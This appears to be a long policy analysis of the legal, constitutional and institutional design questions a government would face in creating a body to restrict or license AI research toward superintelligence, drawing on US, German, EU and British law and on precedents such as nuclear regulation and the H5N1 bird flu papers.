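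Two years later, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the rule since 1984 that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If a statute restricted research that "materially advances" AI toward superintelligence and gave no further detail, a judge could rule that a better way of filtering data doesn't count, even if the body's experts disagreed.

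Congress can avoid some of this by expressly giving the agency the job of defining a term, which *Loper Bright* allows as long as Congress supplies a principle to guide it. A statute that sets outer limits and has the body keep examples current would fit this rule. The wording has to be especially clear if researchers can go to prison, because courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand.

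### Rulemaking against the pace of AI

Under the ordinary procedure described by Mark and Scher, an agency sends a significant rule to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and then sends the final version back for up to 90 more. These steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the computation needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, it halves in 240 days, and if it falls 10-fold a year, it drops to less than a quarter. A body that had to follow this procedure could not change its definition within 90 days.

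Reporting rules face a further delay because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get the budget office's approval before putting the same questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher give a total of 208 days for this process, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total leaves out the final 60-day review.

An agency can skip public comment on a rule if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2004 an appeals court accepted this for a rule that let officials revoke the licenses of pilots they considered a security risk, even though the rule came more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But in 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport, partly because the health agency had skipped public comment without good cause.

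Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the body from both budget-office review and public comment. Exempting it from budget-office review seems easier to justify, because public comment lets a tuberculosis laboratory, or its equivalent in AI, tell officials that a definition covers harmless work. A temporary rule could take effect at once and stay open to comment while it is in force. The body would still have to explain its decisions, since courts can cancel a rule that ignores important evidence.

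### What a refused applicant can demand

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without *due process of law*, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Someone who holds a license has a stronger claim to these protections than someone applying for one. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract had run out had no right to a hearing, because nothing entitled him to another year. But in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia could not suspend the license of an uninsured driver after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be at fault.

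The wording of an AI statute therefore affects what a refused applicant can demand. A team whose work meets the listed criteria is entitled to approval if the body *must* approve such work, but probably not if the body *may* approve it. Mark and Scher recommend licenses that lapse unless renewed, so that nobody acquires an indefinite right to continue. When the danger is immediate, the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago seized rotten poultry. Where a refusal stops someone from publishing, the *Freedman* safeguards apply however Congress words the entitlement.

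### What existing statutes allow

Mark and Scher find no existing statute that would fill the gap in federal powers over AI research. The president's general power to classify covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies and make them fill defense orders first. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, and nobody challenged this in court before President Trump revoked the order. But the Act exists to secure supplies, so it is a poor basis for stopping research.

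Export law goes further. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. Legion, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that the order exceeded the laws on export control, emergency economic powers and administrative procedure, according to MLex (2026). Legion also said that each day without the model threatened its survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Because of the exemption, its better arguments were that Commerce had gone beyond its powers or broken the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court nothing to decide.

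An AI body that relied on export law would also be bound by that law's exemptions for published research and widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review notes the software exemption as a possible defense for Anthropic.

### Germany, the EU Charter and the International Covenant

Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, says that "research and teaching shall be free" and gives the legislature no general power to restrict them. A law may limit research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life, and the limit must be proportionate. Courts judge this by asking whether the restriction serves its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

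This test is demanding, but it doesn't require proof of imminent disaster. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields that also covered research plots. Nobody had proved that the crops were dangerous, but the court accepted that the legislature could act while the science was still uncertain. A government worried about superintelligence is in roughly the same position.

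An order not to run an experiment would therefore need more justification in Germany than in the United States, because it limits a right that the German constitution names. It is less clear how German courts would treat limits on publication. Article 5(1) also forbids censorship, which German courts understand as requiring official approval before publication. A duty to submit every AI paper to the body might violate this ban, while a law against publishing a defined kind of result might be upheld.

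The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union would apply to a body created by EU law. Under Article 13 of the Charter, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows proportionate limits that are set out in law and leave the essence of the right intact. A ban on one class of training methods could pass this test, but a ban on all machine learning would be much harder to justify.

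Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 4 permits limits set by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020, the UN committee that monitors the Covenant endorsed precaution where research might cause unacceptable harm and the science is unsettled. China has ratified the Covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so it would add little to an American researcher's case.

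### Clauses for a statute

An American statute would need at least the following clauses. Most of them would also help a European government show that its restrictions were proportionate.

- Findings that describe the dangers and the evidence for them, so that a court can see what interest the government is protecting.
- A definition of restricted research by its results, with express authority for the body to define listed terms. It should exclude anything already public. National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) offers a model for keeping it narrow. That panel would have left university research alone unless the technology met every one of its criteria, including rapid development and a short path from basic science to application. Another was that no other country could supply the information without equally secure controls.
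- A power over experiments, in its own section, based on what the experiment or the resulting system could do.
- A power to delay publication for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days. The delay would lapse unless the body went to court, where it would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage.
- Permission to issue temporary rules at once and take comments while they are in force, with an exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act.
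- Criteria and deadlines for applications, with written reasons for a refusal and a hearing before the body revokes a license. In an emergency, the hearing could follow within days.
- A duty on researchers to report specified facts, and a duty on the body to keep trade secrets confidential.
- Money for technical staff. Lawfare argues that a licensing regime needs a regulator with enough resources and expertise, and judges will expect the body to explain its decisions.
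- Prompt review by a named court, with a procedure for secret evidence.
- A severability clause, which keeps the rest of the statute in force if a court strikes down one part. The power over publication is the part most likely to fall, and without this clause the power over experiments could fall with it.

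## Placing the body in government and choosing its members

A legislature could write all of these clauses well and still create a weak regulator, because the regulator's strength also depends on who uses its powers and who can fire them. The main options are a cabinet department, a unit inside an existing agency, an independent commission, a private body that companies fund under state supervision, and an advisory board that can only recommend. They differ in how far politicians and companies can influence them, how quickly they can act, and whether they can attract experts and handle secrets.

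### A cabinet department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence led by a cabinet secretary. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and need its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar, who proposed the bill, describe an advisory board of AI experts that would give the department independent scientific advice, but they don't say the board could block a decision.

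The secretary would also decide which work needs permission. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the secretary's office would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers.

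A single cabinet secretary can lower a threshold quickly if a new method makes small training runs dangerous, but a successor can raise it just as quickly. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A secretary who shared that view could raise the threshold until it covered no existing company, without Congress repealing anything. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, argues that a cabinet-level regulator would be open to politicization in any case. For example, a company on good terms with the White House might get its approval sooner than a rival.

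A new department also takes time to set up, which would prolong the Act's pause on advanced development. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. If the AI department also took a year to open and had its first rules drafted by then, the 240 days of ordinary procedure would still extend the pause to about 20 months.

The House version of the bill, H.R. 10538, is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Wilkins expects Democrats to have a majority then but isn't sure moderate Democrats will support the bill.

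### Units inside Energy and Commerce

A unit in an existing agency can start sooner than a new agency. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced as S. 2938, would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The program would offer classified tests in which testers as skilled as real attackers try to get around a model's safeguards.

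The program could not refuse approval, so a developer that cooperates could release its system whatever the tests found. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to committee in September 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

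The Department of Energy already has staff with security clearances, supercomputers and national laboratories, and it runs the Restricted Data system for nuclear secrets. But it also promotes AI. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the department is building an AI platform to speed up scientific research. If the department housed the new body, the secretary responsible for that platform would also have to decide whether the methods behind it were too dangerous to develop.

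The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, would assign the job to the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates AI models for the department. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and the center would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from companies.

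CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate systems and license private auditors. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would each have to hire a licensed auditor. A small laboratory with less revenue would escape the audit even if it found a much cheaper training method that was dangerous. The auditors would also have a conflict of interest, because their income would come from the companies they audit. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that it found wasn't independent or used obsolete methods, but it might not detect these problems.

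An earlier example of a unit in an existing agency is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Governments also have a diplomatic reason to prefer existing agencies. In September 2026 the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. That advice suits AI in medical devices or cars, which already have regulators, but general-purpose AI research has no regulator.

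### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power shows what can happen when one agency both promotes and regulates a technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian members, took over the American bomb program in 1947. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it the further tasks of encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and licensing those plants for safety.

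These tasks came into conflict in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety committee reported that it had too little information to be confident the reactor could run safely there. The AEC kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could answer the open questions before it asked to operate the reactor. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

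Congress reacted to the dispute in 1957 by writing the safety committee into law and making it publish its reports. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from its development staff, but both still worked for the same five commissioners. At hearings in 1972, several of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling, which is meant to keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant.

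In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and the weapons and development programs went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split didn't change attitudes at once, because the NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. More recent critics complain of the opposite fault, arguing that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gets blamed for accidents but not for delays. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

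Placing the AI body in the Department of Energy would recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. A separate body would avoid that conflict. Requiring the body to estimate how much legitimate work each restriction stops would discourage needless refusals without making it responsible for the industry's growth.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of a commission's independence

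The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of an independent commission. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving any of these reasons, and a Supreme Court decision a year later makes it very doubtful that the statutory protection still holds.

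The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled 6–3 for the president on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire the commissioners who exercise it. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of commissions.

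The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises that power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". This includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name. A body that restricts private research would probably do all three, so courts would very likely strike down a clause that protects its members from dismissal.

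The Federal Reserve keeps its protection because the Court, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI body couldn't claim. Roberts also accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). His examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. An advisory board might also qualify, because it gives no orders to private parties, but no court has ruled on that question since *Slaughter*.

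The Court also left open whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders. The question matters for the head of the technical staff, who might have the power to widen a restriction immediately. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted that such open questions would cause chaos in agencies and lower courts.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum attendance for votes (a quorum) and supermajority voting, but warns that such rules can slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

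Suppose the body has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to lift a restriction, so the three can't lift one alone. If the president fires the other two, nobody can lift a restriction until the Senate confirms a replacement. But if restrictions expire each year unless four members vote to renew them, the same two firings would end every restriction within a year. An empty body would also block any research that needs its approval. The National Labor Relations Board had no quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox.

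The statute should state what happens when the body cannot vote. It could keep existing restrictions in force for a fixed period and let career staff renew routine approvals. It could also let the chair act alone in an emergency. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received this power in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident showed how slowly five commissioners make decisions.

Congress may find it hard to take back powers it has delegated. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the powers of agencies he controls, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. An expiry date, like the seven-year limit in S. 2938, avoids this problem because the powers end unless Congress votes to continue them.

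Britain has no equivalent to these American constraints, so a bill there, such as the one from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, could protect a regulator's members from dismissal if Parliament agreed.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. It needs approval for most of its rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that can also overturn its penalties.

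An industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, could pay more than the government does and hire people who know how the companies work. It also wouldn't depend on Congress for its budget. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI. If five companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could do serious damage by withholding it. A compulsory levy that the government sets and collects would reduce this risk.

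The companies would also know more than the officials supervising them. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and examiners from FINRA and the SEC missed the fraud for years. Board members from leading AI companies might support restricting a method that mainly helps their smaller rivals. FINRA limits this kind of influence by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives.

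Courts limit what a private regulator can do by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private organization probably can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI regulator would need a public agency to confirm any order that stopped research. It would also have to cover people outside the industry. A professor who develops a new optimizer on eight chips has no reason to join an association of AI companies, so rules that bind only members would miss some of the research that chip limits also miss.

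### Advisory boards

An advisory board attracts experts easily because they can keep their jobs, but the officials it advises can ignore it. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

Advice has more influence when people can read it. After 1957 the AEC had to make its safety committee's advice public, so it could still overrule the committee but could no longer hide that it had done so. An AI statute could copy this rule and also require the secretary to publish reasons for rejecting the board's advice, leaving out details that would help someone reproduce a method.

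The government can also control advisers by deciding who gets the security clearance needed to see secret evidence. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, in part because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and this ended his work as a government consultant. US courts rarely review such decisions on their merits. A president who couldn't fire an adviser or commissioner might therefore still be able to exclude them from every important case by withdrawing their clearance.

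| Form | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet department | Low, since the president can fire its head | Slow to set up, then fast | Has to build a staff from nothing | Good once staff have clearance | The president's allies |
| Unit in an existing agency | Low | Quick to set up and to act | Strong at Energy, thinner at Commerce | Best at Energy | The agency's own duty to promote AI |
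| Independent commission | Moderate, through voting rules and party balance | Slow unless the chair has emergency powers | Good if members have their own technical staff | Good, but members need clearance | Whoever controls appointments |
| Industry-funded body | High from politicians, low from companies | Fast on standards, slower when an agency must confirm orders | Strong, with higher pay | Limited for private staff | The largest companies |
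| Advisory board | Possibly high | Cannot act by itself | Strong, mostly part-time | Depends on clearances | Officials who pick agreeable members, and members' employers |

No form does well in every column, but a government can combine them. For example, a commission could decide cases and contract with the Department of Energy's laboratories to test methods. The commission would need some technical staff of its own to check the laboratories' work.

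### Britain's embryo authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is a closer model for research than any of the American agencies, because it licenses individual projects. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority with strong lay membership. Parliament then created the HFEA in 1990, and it began work in 1991. Fees from fertility clinics provide most of its income.

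Parliament made the most contested decisions itself. It allowed embryo research but prohibited keeping an embryo alive for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's main axis, if that comes sooner. The HFEA can't license an exception. For everything below the limit, the Act sets two main tests:

- The project must be necessary or desirable for a purpose on a statutory list, such as understanding serious disease, infertility or miscarriage.
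- The HFEA must be satisfied that the research needs human embryos, so a team that could use animal embryos or cell lines instead should not get a license.

These tests left room for new techniques. In 2016 the HFEA allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in human embryos, a technique Parliament had not foreseen in 1990. The team wanted to learn which genes an embryo needs in its first week.

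The 14-day limit has lasted partly because it hardly restricted researchers for its first 25 years. Until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for even 13 days. Once the limit began to stop experiments, pressure to change it grew, and in 2024 the HFEA itself proposed extending it to 28 days. Only Parliament can make that change. Such a slow procedure protects a promise to the public, but it would not update rules fast enough to keep up with AI.

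An AI body could use a version of the second test. A team that wants to study deception in a more capable model would have to explain why existing models are not sufficient. The first test is harder to adapt, since almost any improvement to general-purpose AI is desirable for medicine. The HFEA also has a much smaller task. It licenses a few dozen research projects at most, while a single AI conference accepts thousands of papers a year.

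### Lay members and conflicts of interest

The 1990 Act keeps doctors and embryo researchers from controlling the HFEA. Nobody who has been a doctor, worked with embryos or funded such research may be its chair or deputy chair. Such people must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats. Lawyers and a historian, Lisa Jardine, have chaired the HFEA. If an AI body had a chair, a deputy and nine other members, the same rule would give three or four of the 11 seats to people who had worked in AI.

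Lay members can judge whether a benefit is worth a risk, and whether an applicant has answered a question or avoided it. They can't tell whether a training method will save more computation at a larger scale, so they need staff who can test it. Adding lay members doesn't necessarily make a body stricter. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at first consisted almost entirely of scientists. In late 1978 the government more than doubled its size and gave about a third of the seats to people with backgrounds in fields such as law and public policy, but NIH kept relaxing its rules over the next few years.

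US criminal law forbids federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also bars many of its staff from owning shares in nuclear companies. AI researchers would find a ban on owning shares harder to obey because their shares are often in private companies and can't be sold freely. A blind trust doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the member knows that it contains shares in their former employer. The statute could make appointment conditional on the company buying back the shares at an independent valuation, though a company might then use a generous price to gain the member's favor.

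A professor who owns no shares in a company may still depend on it for research money or free computing, and an official may hope to work for one. Members should disclose all of these ties, but a rule that excludes everyone who has them could leave the body without experts. For example, the body's four experts might come from four leading companies, all of which could use an optimizer under review. If all four experts had to step aside, the lay members would decide alone.

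One solution is to bar current employees and shareholders completely, but let former employees take part in general questions once they have sold their shares. They would step aside only when the applicant was their former employer or one of its close competitors. The body could fill the gap with outside reviewers from universities or other countries.

### Pay, cooling-off periods and the supply of experts

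The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the scale allows. It would also let the Department of Labor appoint up to 20 AI experts, but only at the top grade of the ordinary scale. If CAISI spent half of its $100 million on staff who each cost $400,000, including benefits and support, it could employ 125 people, which is enough to test a selection of methods but far too few to read every laboratory's research plans.

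Security rules further reduce the supply of qualified people. A US clearance normally requires citizenship, which rules out the many foreign researchers at the laboratories. Temporary staff from universities or companies can help, but the Great American draft would require them to certify that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions". A visiting researcher could therefore test an optimizer for the body but probably couldn't vote on whether to restrict it.

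Officials who leave for a company may have read the unpublished methods of every major AI laboratory. Most US cooling-off rules stop former officials from lobbying their old agency, typically for one or two years, but don't stop them from taking the job. The body should therefore bar its former officials from related technical work for a time, as well as from lobbying.

The right length for a ban on returning to industry depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. If training methods improve 3-fold a year, ordinary progress takes one year to match a method that saves a factor of three, and about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) to match one that saves a factor of ten. Few researchers would accept a two-year ban without pay. If the body paid them in full for two years after a four-year term, each year of work would cost 50 percent more in salary. A cheaper rule would ban only people who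 had seen the most valuable methods for the full two years, and let others return after six months.

A ban would put some experts out of work, and the body could hire them to recognize attempts to continue the research elsewhere. Some of them would want the ban lifted so that they could return to their old work. They could still advise on how a method works, but the body should be careful about letting them vote on whether to keep it banned.

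## Deciding an individual case

Most of the body's work will be on single projects. A team wants to run an experiment or publish a result, and the body has to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Somebody screens the case, experts examine it, the researcher answers questions, and the body gives a decision with reasons by a deadline. The best public record of such a review concerns two papers on bird flu, which US officials examined only after the scientists had finished their experiments.

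### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of those who catch it die. Until 2011 scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Two NIH-funded teams tested this in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin combined the gene for one H5N1 surface protein with genes from an H1N1 virus. Both viruses spread between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's hybrid killed none of the animals, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

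In October 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013), its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was not binding on the researchers or the journals. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

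On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

In February the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised both papers. The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time its members questioned the authors, heard from health officials and foreign experts, and received new security information in a classified briefing. They unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

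The two sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what Fouchier's virus did. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the virus did spread this way and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain. The majority also expected the list of mutations to help health officials recognize dangerous strains in birds and other animals, but the minority replied that natural strains might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

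Kawaoka believed the board changed its advice because it better understood what the work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, though he had a stake in that explanation. The papers, the evidence and the people at the meeting had all changed since December, so it is hard to say how much the researchers' testimony mattered. One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the board's new advice.

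The board's December advice relied on a secure channel for sharing the details left out of publication, but at the end of March the government still had no workable one, partly for legal reasons. The realistic choice was therefore to give the details to everyone or to nobody. An AI body that wants to allow partial publication should set up such a channel before its first case.

NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

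### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials argued that sending the paper to an American journal meant exporting sensitive technology, which requires a license under European Union rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier at first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the license on 27 April 2012, a week after the American decision.

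Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that researchers don't need a license to publish. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research, but in September 2013 a district court ruled that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and so fell outside the exemption. In July 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a license, reasoning that the center already had one and so had nothing to gain from the case. After three years of argument, European virologists with similar papers still couldn't be sure whether the rules applied to them.

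Most of these troubles came from reviewing the work so late. By autumn 2011 the viruses existed, both teams knew how to make them, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. Officials could only try to control the text. Fouchier's paper came out about eight months after he submitted it, and researchers not involved in either paper stopped related experiments for a year. The NSABB itself concluded that officials should find such problems early in a project, long before a manuscript is ready.

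A late review of an AI method could achieve even less, because the method may already be in a shared code repository. But an early review relies on guesses about what a project will find. Scher proposes that high-risk laboratories register their research plans in advance and submit their results before publication, though he concedes that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A body reviewing AI research would need both checks, since each catches cases that the other misses.

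### Four projects under the P3CO framework

The US government moved toward earlier review after the H5N1 dispute. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a process for reviewing such work before funding it, known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight).

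GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the US government reviewed funding for research on enhanced pathogens. The funding agency first decided whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If so, the agency referred it to a group of officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, who judged it against eight criteria. For example, the expected benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question equally well. The group then advised the agency, which made the final decision and could add safety conditions to the grant.

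The group reviewed only four projects, according to HHS. NIH had funded two of them in 2013 and then halted their riskier experiments under the 2014 pause. Both went to the group in 2018, and the funding agency released the money in 2019 with changes to lower the risks. A third project, referred in 2019, received money only for the parts that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The fourth, referred in 2024, received no funding.

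Here too, reviewing work after it had begun was disruptive. The first two projects had already passed scientific review and received grants, and then waited more than four years for a decision on the disputed experiments. Their teams spent the money on other research in the meantime.

It is hard to tell whether four P3CO cases is too few. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year on the agents listed in the dual-use policies. Most of these were probably not meant to make a pathogen more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute also let applicants remove the risky part of a proposal instead of sending it for review, so P3CO may have stopped more work than its four cases suggest.

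But HHS couldn't show that it had seen every case that mattered. The reviewers could examine only what a funding agency chose to refer, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials said the wording was clear, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to err on the side of including projects.

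The auditors also criticized HHS for not publishing the reviewers' qualifications or explaining how they applied the eight criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their perceived connection with this research, and that publishing details could expose applicants' ideas. These are good reasons to withhold names and methods, but not to withhold all the reasoning.

The public accounts of the 2019 project conflict as a result. HHS reports that the group found the project's riskier part unacceptable as proposed. But according to the 2023 audit, the group found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to safer methods. GAO reports that HHS had still not carried out the auditors' recommendations by December 2025.

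The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology replaced P3CO. An independent body now reviews projects for the whole government, so the funding agency no longer reviews its own, according to Mondaq. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as banning federal money for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

### How a case reaches the body

Most cases would start with an application. The legislature must decide whether researchers submit every project or only those they think the rules cover. The 2026 biology policy relies on researchers and their institutions to assess their own work, and they can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a breach. Self-assessment keeps the number of applications down, but it fails when an honest team misjudges its own results. An AI body could require the largest laboratories to submit every project and let other researchers assess their own.

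A funder, a journal or a colleague can also refer cases. In 2011 the journals and their peer reviewers recognized that the H5N1 papers could be misused. The body should also be able to review a project that nobody has referred, which the P3CO group could not do.

A team that discovers a restricted method by accident should have to report it. But many researchers would keep quiet if they could lose their license by reporting. The statute could protect anyone who stops work and reports within, say, seven days, unless they were looking for the method. Officials told GAO only that they "may" require notice of unexpected results under P3CO, but an AI license should always require it.

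### Screening 20,000 submissions

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI, and he suggests using automated classifiers to speed up reviews. Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because most research is harmless.

Suppose the body gets 20,000 submissions a year, of which 100 truly fall under the rules. The classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both restricted and harmless work. It flags

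0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 19,900 = 95 + 995 = 1,090 submissions.

About 91 percent of these 1,090 cases are harmless. If experts spend 20 hours on each case, they need 21,800 hours, or about 13 full-time reviewers working 1,700 hours a year. Five restricted projects go ahead unnoticed.

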